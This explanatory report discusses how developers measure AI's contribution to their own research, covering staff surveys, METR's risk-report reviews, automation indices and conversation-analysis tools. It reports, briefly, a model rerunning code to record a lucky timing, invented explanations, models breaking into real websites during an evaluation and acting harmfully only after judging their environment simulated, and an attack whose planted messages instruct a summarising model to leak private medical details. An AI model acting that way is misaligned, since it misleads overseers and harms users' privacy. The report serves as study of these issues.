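The public record is fairly good evidence that nobody has fully automated a field with Opus 4.6. Many users had strong reasons to build better scaffolds for it, and together they made far more attempts than 16 people could. A company that succeeded might keep quiet at first, so the lack of reports isn't proof, but full automation would be hard to hide for long.

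The staff may well have been right, but an outsider couldn't tell from the survey. The public can report on a model only after its release, so the outside evidence can't inform the decision to release it. Anthropic ran its survey to help decide what safeguards to have in place before release. At that stage, a developer can use tests, its own staff and a few outside evaluators. If the tests have saturated, how well it questions its staff matters a great deal.

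### How the next surveys changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a survey of 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would go down after a clarifying conversation, as they had before, but didn't hold one this time.

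| Model | Respondents | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 heavy users | None believed it could |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 staff in varied roles | At first, 2 said already and 3 said likely within three months; after follow-up, Anthropic reported none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 staff | 1 said already and 4 gave a 50% chance within three months; no follow-up |

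The headline results for the last two models jump from none to five. The first answers hardly changed, with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 and at most five of 18 for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking advance on the older model. The samples are small and a "50% chance" is not quite the same as "likely", so the comparison doesn't support a strong conclusion either way. But it shows that a change in follow-up procedure can be mistaken for a change in the model.

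By then the question also fitted the policy less well, because a model could replace every L4 and still not reach Anthropic's rewritten threshold. A model now crosses that threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

Anthropic treated the survey as supporting evidence. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company calls this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It also admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to explain to others.

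An executive who talks to many teams can take in much more than a form with 18 responses, and can ask what people mean. But outsiders can't inspect an executive's impressions the way METR inspected a questionnaire and found its flaws. To make the judgement easier to assess, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also gives five examples of shortcomings relative to human researchers and four of successful internal use.

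### Do people judge AI's effect on their own work correctly?

METR had another reason to doubt the survey. In 2025, it ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps experienced open-source developers. When they could use AI was decided at random, so any difference in how long the work took should have come from the AI and not from the choice of tasks. The AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down, but they believed the tools had made them faster.

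METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially instead of slowing them down. It also says that this kind of trial has become unreliable, for two reasons that both make AI look less helpful than it is.

Some developers declined to take part in the study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI would cut her total from 10 hours to 7.5, saving 25%. If she keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the researchers see only the other seven tasks, where AI cuts the total from 7 hours to 6, saving about 14%.

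Many developers also now run several agents at once. For example, two tasks might each take a person two hours, while two agents working side by side might take three hours for each. Timing each task separately would show a slowdown, but the developer would finish both tasks in three hours instead of four.

The 2025 result is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, though it doesn't measure how far people misjudge current models. The method that exposed the error no longer works, and METR is looking for alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

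Anthropic has continued to ask its staff how much its models raise their productivity. The 16 who assessed Opus 4.6 estimated increases of between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100% (a doubling). In such a small group, one answer can change the mean a lot. If all 16 gave an estimate, removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. The median is a better guide to the typical answer, but the wide range suggests that people either do very different work or understand the question differently.

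Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a larger poll, from March 2026, of 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This was sensible, because people might otherwise have counted minor tools and tidying-up that they would never have done by hand.

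Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the question, and because METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster, based on other internal measures such as the amount of code its engineers produce.

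The two medians, a doubling and a quadrupling, do not show that the newer model was twice as useful. The second poll reached many more people and asked them to compare their output with what it would be without any AI, while the published account of the first gives only respondents' estimates of the gain from using Opus 4.6. To measure how opinion changes, a developer would need to ask the same kinds of people the same question after each release.

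These estimates are hard to make, even for a careful person. An engineer has to imagine how long her month's work would have taken without AI, and she may not have worked that way for a year. She may also think mainly of the parts that AI speeds up. If half of her job is writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, her total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so she works only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has noticed a similar effect across the company, where human code review has become a bottleneck because AI now writes so much of the code.

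A gain in individual output may also speed up AI progress by a smaller factor. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argues that, other things being equal, each person's productivity would have to much more than double for the rate of progress to double, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. A fourfold gain in output, even if real, could therefore fit the company's view that Mythos Preview had not doubled the rate of progress.

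Staff may overstate or understate a model's abilities. People who overestimate how much AI helps them may be too quick to say that it could replace a colleague, but they may be too slow to say so if no seems to be the expected answer on a questionnaire. Nobody knows which effect was larger in the Opus 4.6 survey. METR's main complaint about self-reports of this kind is that they are poorly calibrated, and discounting them by a fixed amount to correct for overconfidence would not fix that.

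The survey's main question was even harder, because it asked people to predict what a model could do with tools that did not exist yet. METR was especially doubtful that staff could judge the upper limits of models they had not used much. In the Opus 4.6 system card, for example, the model sped up a piece of low-level code 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard one. Someone who had used only the standard scaffold would have had little reason to expect this. Several respondents did think that the model had enough "raw power" for L4-level work but was held back by its tools and its grasp of context. They expected these problems to take significant effort to fix.

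### Failures, workarounds and unexpected uses

Staff are much more useful for describing particular events than for making forecasts. In both the Opus 4.6 and the Mythos Preview surveys, they said that the model struggled to manage ambiguous, week-long tasks alone, didn't understand the organisation's priorities and lacked "taste", such as the ability to find simple solutions. Those who tried Opus 4.6 added that it had trouble revising its plans after learning something new and often missed consequences of a change when no test covered them. These descriptions fit what researchers later saw in the logs of the two AI-written papers that reviewers rejected, where the agents ran experiments well but settled on ideas too early. The descriptions are better evidence than any of the surveys' percentages because different people using different models describe similar faults.

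People may also find it easier to compare models than to judge one in absolute terms. Nobody in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. To answer that question, respondents only had to compare tools they had used, rather than imagine a future scaffold or a month without AI.

The examples from Mythos Preview show that a single episode can explain much more than a rating. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise cases from employees' reports of problems, and people checked them. In one, a user wanted to know whether some of Anthropic's own software would accept two user messages in a row. The model first answered that it would, and invented a reason for some puzzling code. It then answered, just as confidently, that the software would reject them. When the user asked it to run a test, which it could easily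 have done at the start, the messages went through.

In another case, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting software to a different type of chip and caught four factual errors during the conversation. The user had asked the model to check its facts twice and still found mistakes afterwards, including a function that didn't exist. The model could usually correct an error once the user questioned it, so the errors came more from a failure to check than from a lack of knowledge.

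A user reported that the model, while trying to speed up a program, ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished the useful work. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky timing. The model noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a single run of 7.473 as a new best. A benchmark that kept only the fastest time would have rewarded this habit, which would make a human researcher's results untrustworthy.

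Anthropic also uses such cases to address the objection that better elicitation would remove the failures. It says several full-time employees had been working on these faults for months, and it doesn't expect more feedback or better prompts to get rid of them in general. This testimony is more persuasive than a forecast on a form because it reports what people with strong commercial reasons to fix the problem had tried.

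People can also report uses that no test designer had in mind. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody can check that estimate, because nobody would have spent four years on the work, but other people at the company can verify the fixes and the fall in errors. Anthropic says that its staff also use Claude to build exploratory tools and to do cleanup they had put off for years.

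Some observations would be hard to get from anyone but the people involved. One Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues used to ask each other for help with a broken script, which left them owing each other small favors and gave them some awareness of each other's work. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favor to return, the employee wrote, but each request is "a lost bid for human collaboration". The employee regrets part of the same change that emptied the office hours at OpenAI.

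Anthropic chose which quotations and failures to publish, so the selection doesn't show how common any of them are. Employees also can't report errors they never noticed, and people are most likely to miss mistakes that look convincing. But an evaluator can use a report of a specific failure to decide what to look for. Once a user has described the model rerunning identical code to get a better time, the evaluator can search thousands of transcripts for the same behaviour and count how often it happens.

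## What do a developer's internal documents and figures show?

METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey because the company had shown it documents the public can't read. These included an internal review of the risk report and results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its own research. From an earlier review, METR also had Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions and five passages the company had cut from a published report.

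A developer's staff write most internal documents to get work done, such as fixing a fault or deciding whether to release a model. They have less reason to impress readers than someone writing an announcement, but each type of document has limits.

| Internal document | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review of a model or report | Which objections people raised before publication | Whether they kept other objections to themselves |
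| Unpublished test result | How a model did on tasks it is unlikely to have seen in training | How many other tests the developer ran, and how they turned out |
| Deployment decision | What the developer was willing to do with a model | How much danger, cost and competition each counted |
| Incident ticket (the record staff open when something goes wrong) | That a model did a particular thing at least once | How often it does so, or what nobody noticed |
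| Usage dashboard (a running count of who uses a model, and for what) | How much work staff give the model | Whether the work was any good |

Usage figures are easy to misread. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company limited it to more secure computing environments. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the computing power allotted to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allotment for other models rose by 17.2%. Someone who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that researchers had found Astra disappointing.

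Incident tickets are more direct evidence, but they exist only for what someone noticed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, reports that the company's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It then tried to reproduce the incidents in simulation, where the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the company is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

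### How METR grades a risk report

A risk report combines evidence from many such documents into one argument. In its review of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), METR picked out five major claims and assessed each on up to three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, without leaving ambiguities that it could easily clear up by sharing more. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is. Agreement is whether METR itself believes the claim, given the report and everything else it knows.

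METR also grades each problem by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

One of the five claims was that the risk from automated research in any important field was low for the time being, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such work. Anthropic had mainly examined AI research, which it treated as an "early proxy" for other fields because it expected any model that could automate dangerous biology or cyber research to show similar abilities in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for it. Research could also speed up dramatically without being fully automated. METR therefore recorded a significant issue with the claim's rigour and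 marked its own agreement as "uncertain", while agreeing with the other four claims.

To fill the gap, METR suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields, running randomised trials of how much AI helps, or asking experts who had tried to automate their own work. In its August report, Anthropic looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and semiconductors, but thezvi notes that its estimate of a 10% speed-up in robotics came from one interviewee.

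Grading information and reasoning separately also shows which problems a correction would fix. In its original review, METR treated the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue with the information. It dropped this issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It kept its objections to the reasoning because the survey would still be weak even if it were described accurately.

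METR gave no critical grades, but says it might have if there had been no outside evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The severity grades therefore depend on how much the conclusion relies on the flawed evidence, and the same survey could get a worse grade if nobody outside the company had tested the model. METR can also agree with a document's conclusion without approving of the document. In a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because of its experience with earlier models, even though it thought Claude Opus 4 might be doing some misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal.

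### Measuring how much of the research AI does

METR recommended that Anthropic also report leading indicators of AI progress, such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency (the computing power needed to reach a given result). Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly published figures on how much research work AI does.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the total includes lines generated by ordinary software. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, so the gap between the two figures is not by itself evidence that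 Claude's share changed.

Counting lines of code doesn't measure how much each line matters. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's newer R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The levels, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then over 90% of the work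 was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's models rated the work, and they might rate other versions of Claude too highly or overlook mistakes that Claude made. Anthropic could check this by asking people to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

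Even if the ratings are accurate, AI's share of the work can rise without AI taking over anything that people used to lead. Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted research tasks and AI leads one of them. Because small projects take so much less effort with AI, the company adds 34 new tasks, and AI leads all of them. Its share is now 35 out of 134, or 26%, although people still lead the same 99 tasks. Anthropic says that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have been done, so some of the increase may have happened this way. Tracking a fixed list of recurring tasks from month to month would help separate new work from work that AI has taken over.

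OpenAI based its claim to have an "automated research intern" partly on how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, and these success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. However, over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved human intervention. This figure doesn't cover longer tasks, though an intern should also manage some that take several days. Interventions are probably at least as common on those, since OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

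OpenAI's success rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged a session a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A task that succeeds after one human correction could therefore count as a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic.

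OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were producing much more in other categories, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and planning would make up a small share of tokens even if agents did a lot of it. A decision about what to study can take one sentence, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines.

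Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and the newer Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

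Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because Anthropic tested both on the same moments.

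### Why faster coding need not double the pace

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research by making AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the August risk report, AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. It is most concerned about a feedback loop in which AI progress compounds, producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year.

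It may seem odd that Claude could write four-fifths of the code without doubling the pace of research. But suppose researchers spend 30% of their time coding and AI makes 80% of that time free. The same work now takes

1 − (0.30 × 0.80) = 0.76

of the original time, so research goes 1/0.76, or about 1.3, times as fast. More generally, if coding takes up a fraction c of the time and AI removes a fraction f of it, the speed-up is

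1 / (1 − cf).

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the parts of a process that don't get faster limit its overall speed-up. Even if AI cut coding time to zero, the speed-up would be only 1/0.70, or about 1.4. To double the pace in the original example, AI would also have to cut the time spent on everything else by about 37%.

The 80% in this example is a share of time, while Anthropic's figure is a share of lines of code. Engineers still have to tell Claude what to write and check the result. If this work uses up a quarter of the time saved, the speed-up falls from 1.3 to about 1.2. Anthropic could save more time by checking less. Claude now reviews proposed code changes, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. The company says an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents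 on claude.ai, so it would have missed about two-thirds.

The automation index doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled, because it doesn't measure how much time collaboration with AI saves. Suppose its percentages were shares of the time the work would take without AI. At least 64% of the work would then be at the "collaborates" level, with 26% at "leads" and up to 10% below both. If the work that AI leads took people no time at all and collaboration saved a tenth of the time, research would go about 1.5 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. If collaboration saved half, research would go about 2.4 times as fast, well above the threshold.

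These calculations also assume that people keep doing the same mix of work and that nothing else holds them back. Agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for, which might speed up progress more than calculated. But experiments need computing power, which could limit the speedup. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

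A developer can also measure how quickly its models improve. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the index rose between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic set the dividing date. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It could trace the gains to advances by human researchers, and early claims that AI had produced large gains didn't hold up when it investigated them. It also noted that the index is backward-looking, so it reflects the help researchers had from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview.

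This may be right, but it is hard for an outsider to check because it depends on who contributed what to unpublished research. Credit is also hard to divide when a researcher has an idea and agents run the experiments that show it works, since nobody knows how long she would have taken without them. By August, Anthropic's Opus models were on the index's long-term trend and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. thezvi finds it hard to reconcile such a steady trend with the past year's rapid changes, or with Anthropic's own view that AI is speeding up its research.

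Globaia (2026) describes a more recent investigation by METR, which spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It reports roughly twice the usual pace of progress, in connection with well-specified tasks. This summary is second-hand. It doesn't directly contradict the August report, which covers events only up to 15 July and concerns AI progress as a whole, but it is a reason not to assume that the pace is still below the threshold.

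### Internal evidence after the tests saturate

The August report also revealed that Anthropic had a model, called Model 2, whose existence outsiders could not confirm. The company describes it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plan to release it. That is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because, as thezvi points out, it might be specialised for internal work.

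Anthropic tested the model on CoBench, a benchmark built from records of technical problems that its staff had already solved. A model has to find the underlying cause of each problem. Anthropic excluded the problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably, so the company's best models had not saturated the test.

| Model | Score on CoBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
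| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model might fully replace its research staff | 85% |

On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. CoBench shows a larger difference on work like that of the company's researchers. But leaving out the problems that Mythos Preview reliably solved lowers that model's score in particular, so the table may understate how well it compares with the other two. Mythos 5 still scored lower, which suggests that newer models don't always do better at this kind of work.

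The 85% level is Anthropic's own judgement, and diagnosing a fault is only part of a researcher's job. Staff had already recognised that each of these problems was worth solving, and had found an answer. A researcher often has to decide whether an odd result is a fault at all, and whether to spend a week on it.

Descriptions of failures help to fill that gap. They can show that a model has the insights a problem needs but still gives its colleagues results they can't trust, which a higher score on a saturated test would not have revealed. In outside testing before release, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 had found two. That result alone suggests that it was becoming a much better researcher, but Anthropic's system card for the same model also contains the examples of invented explanations and of repeated runs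 to get a lucky timing.

A manager deciding whether to give the model a hard problem would care about the four insights from the test on the unpublished task, while one deciding whether anyone needs to check its work would care more about the invented explanations in the list of failures. To find out how often such failures happen, Anthropic would have to count them in a random sample of sessions.

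### Selective disclosure and admissions

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which of their internal figures to publish, and a developer can have reasons to make its models look either stronger or weaker. A claim that Claude leads 26% of research makes Anthropic look technically advanced, which may help it attract customers and investors. It also supports Anthropic's public argument that the world should have the option to slow AI development. But the claim suggests that the company is approaching its own risk threshold, which could oblige it to do more about safety.

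Admissions of failure are easier to interpret. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on a large number of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious part of the report. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing such a lapse, so there is good reason to believe it happened. Anthropic's warning about lines of code, like OpenAI's figure on human interventions, is also credible because it makes the company's headline claim less impressive.

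But when a company admits a fault, the admission is good evidence only for that fault. The company might have disclosed a smaller problem to make its other claims more credible, or one that would soon have become public anyway. thezvi had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because the company revealed so much that it didn't have to. He found the August report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst, which an outsider can't check from the report alone. thezvi also complains that Anthropic several times conceded an objection and then reached the same conclusion as before, so a reader should check whether an admission changed the related estimate. In this case some did. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

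Developers can make selective disclosure harder by committing to publish the same figures at regular intervals, even when the results are unwelcome. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic plans to do this with its new measures. If a figure then disappears, outsiders will know to ask why. For this to work, the definitions would also have to stay the same, and Anthropic has already reworded some of its risk thresholds. If it changes how it defines work that Claude "leads", it could re-rate earlier months under the new definition and publish both sets of figures.

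## What do records of everyday use show?

A developer can ask its staff how a model has helped them, but it has too many other users to interview and knows most of them only through their conversations with the model. In these conversations, users bring the model problems that no test designer chose. The conversations are also private and too numerous for people to read, so some developers have language models read them and report only what large groups of conversations have in common.

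### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic studies records of everyday use with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then uses these numbers to group the answers.

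Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A Claude model then reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. A final check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts see only descriptions and counts. A woman's questions about her divorce might be counted as one of several hundred conversations under "Explain divorce law and procedure".

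Because the groups come from the conversations themselves, Clio can find uses that nobody thought to look for. It also costs only about $49 for 100,000 conversations. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Judging how a conversation went is harder than identifying its topic. In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that asking what Claude did wrong in each conversation will produce a fault for every one, however small. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. Anthropic discarded one of the Oxford team's questions because its wording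 had probably produced misleading groups.

Nobody can read the conversations behind a group to check its description, so the outside teams tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic found that some questions worked there but gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which are less often casual or creative.

### An attack on the privacy protections

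*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. Suppose the minimum group size is 50, and the attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker writes a message with those details, so that it will be grouped with the person's conversation, and submits 49 copies. If the person's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio summarises it. The copies also contain instructions for the summarising model to reveal the person's illness.

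The researchers tried this on their own copy of Clio, with artificial medical conversations mixed into real ones from WildChat. They extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost every answer they extracted was correct. The model meant to catch private details missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because the company reveals a study's sampling period only afterwards, and the planted messages would have to be picked in the random sample. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the data from the outside studies, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, since outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's details in advance.

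Random sampling makes it much harder to target one person. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker must plant about 49,000 messages to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's conversation still has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. But this protection comes from the sampling, not from the models that are supposed to remove private details.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. This should protect users better, but it will hide rarer uses. If one person gets a model to do something nobody has seen before, that conversation won't appear in the results.

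### What people ask models to do

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used records of this kind to check whether benchmarks test what people use AI for. From a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, they chose job tasks that ChatGPT might complete in half the usual time. They sorted these into six kinds of use, then compared the list with data on over four million Claude prompts. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use.

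| Kind of use | Share of use within the top 100 tasks | Did they find a suitable benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Yes |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Yes |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several kinds of use. Reviewing work is very common but has no widely used benchmark. But its share depends on how the researchers sorted the tasks, and they counted correcting software as both technical assistance and review. The Danish data show where ChatGPT might save time, but not what the workers did with it.

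Counts of use don't measure how good the model's help was. To assess this, Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, studied people who used a language model to value a company. They divided the job into connected subtasks and measured how much of the model's output appeared in each person's work by comparing the two for similar meanings, shared words and matching numbers. They also measured how coherent the model's replies were, how many subtasks each reply covered and how far it went beyond what the person already knew.

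People who used more of the model's output generally produced better work. The benefit was smaller when replies were incoherent, covered too many subtasks or strayed too far from what the person knew. So a model that adds a lot of new information may be less helpful, even though it might score higher on a test of knowledge. The study covers only one kind of task, and people who used more of the output may also have been better at choosing what to use. Lepine and colleagues point out that this kind of detail is lost in Clio's groups, which don't show how a conversation develops from one message to the next.

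### How long agents work unattended

Coding agents leave fuller records, including when they start, stop and ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

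The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that models can work more independently than people let them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". It mentions METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns against comparing this directly with the 45 minutes, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs.

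Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the idea of an overhang, but improvements in the models could also explain it. Anthropic could test the idea properly by giving more freedom to the agents of randomly chosen users and comparing their results with those of other users.

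Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many seem to have switched from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean that they have stopped paying attention.

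Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People most often interrupted it to add technical context or correct something.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions by Claude.

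Session length is a poor measure of how independently an agent works. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. An agent left open for a whole workday might have done less than two hours of work.

### Estimating time saved

Transcripts also offer a way to estimate how much time AI saves without relying on people's own estimates, which can be wrong. The usual measure is

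time-savings factor = time without AI / time with AI.

The log shows roughly how long the work took with AI, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without AI, so researchers ask a model to estimate that time.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations, and the average estimate was 80%. To check Claude's accuracy, Anthropic gave it descriptions of 1,000 software tasks whose real durations were known. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the real times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates (1 would mean the tasks were ranked in exactly the right order). Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

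A bigger problem is that the transcripts leave out work done outside the conversation. In one example, people took 11 minutes to finish curriculum-planning tasks that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. If a teacher then spent an hour checking and correcting the plan, the saving would fall to 74%, and the speedup would fall from about 25 times to just under four.

METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It estimated each person's working time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed something, and had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for the successful work. The engineer's estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the person's own. The person with the highest ratio usually ran more than two agents at once, a way of working that trials with one task at a time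 would miss.

METR checked its model against only 34 human estimates and found that the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of them. It treats the results as a rough upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. If a researcher spends four hours coding at four times her usual speed and four hours in meetings, she does 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, so she is 2.5 times as productive overall.

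Even that may be too high, because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. For one METR employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample. If the same were true of the researcher's coding, and the extra work were worth nothing, she would have done only about 12.5 hours of valuable work, which would lower the factor to about 1.6.

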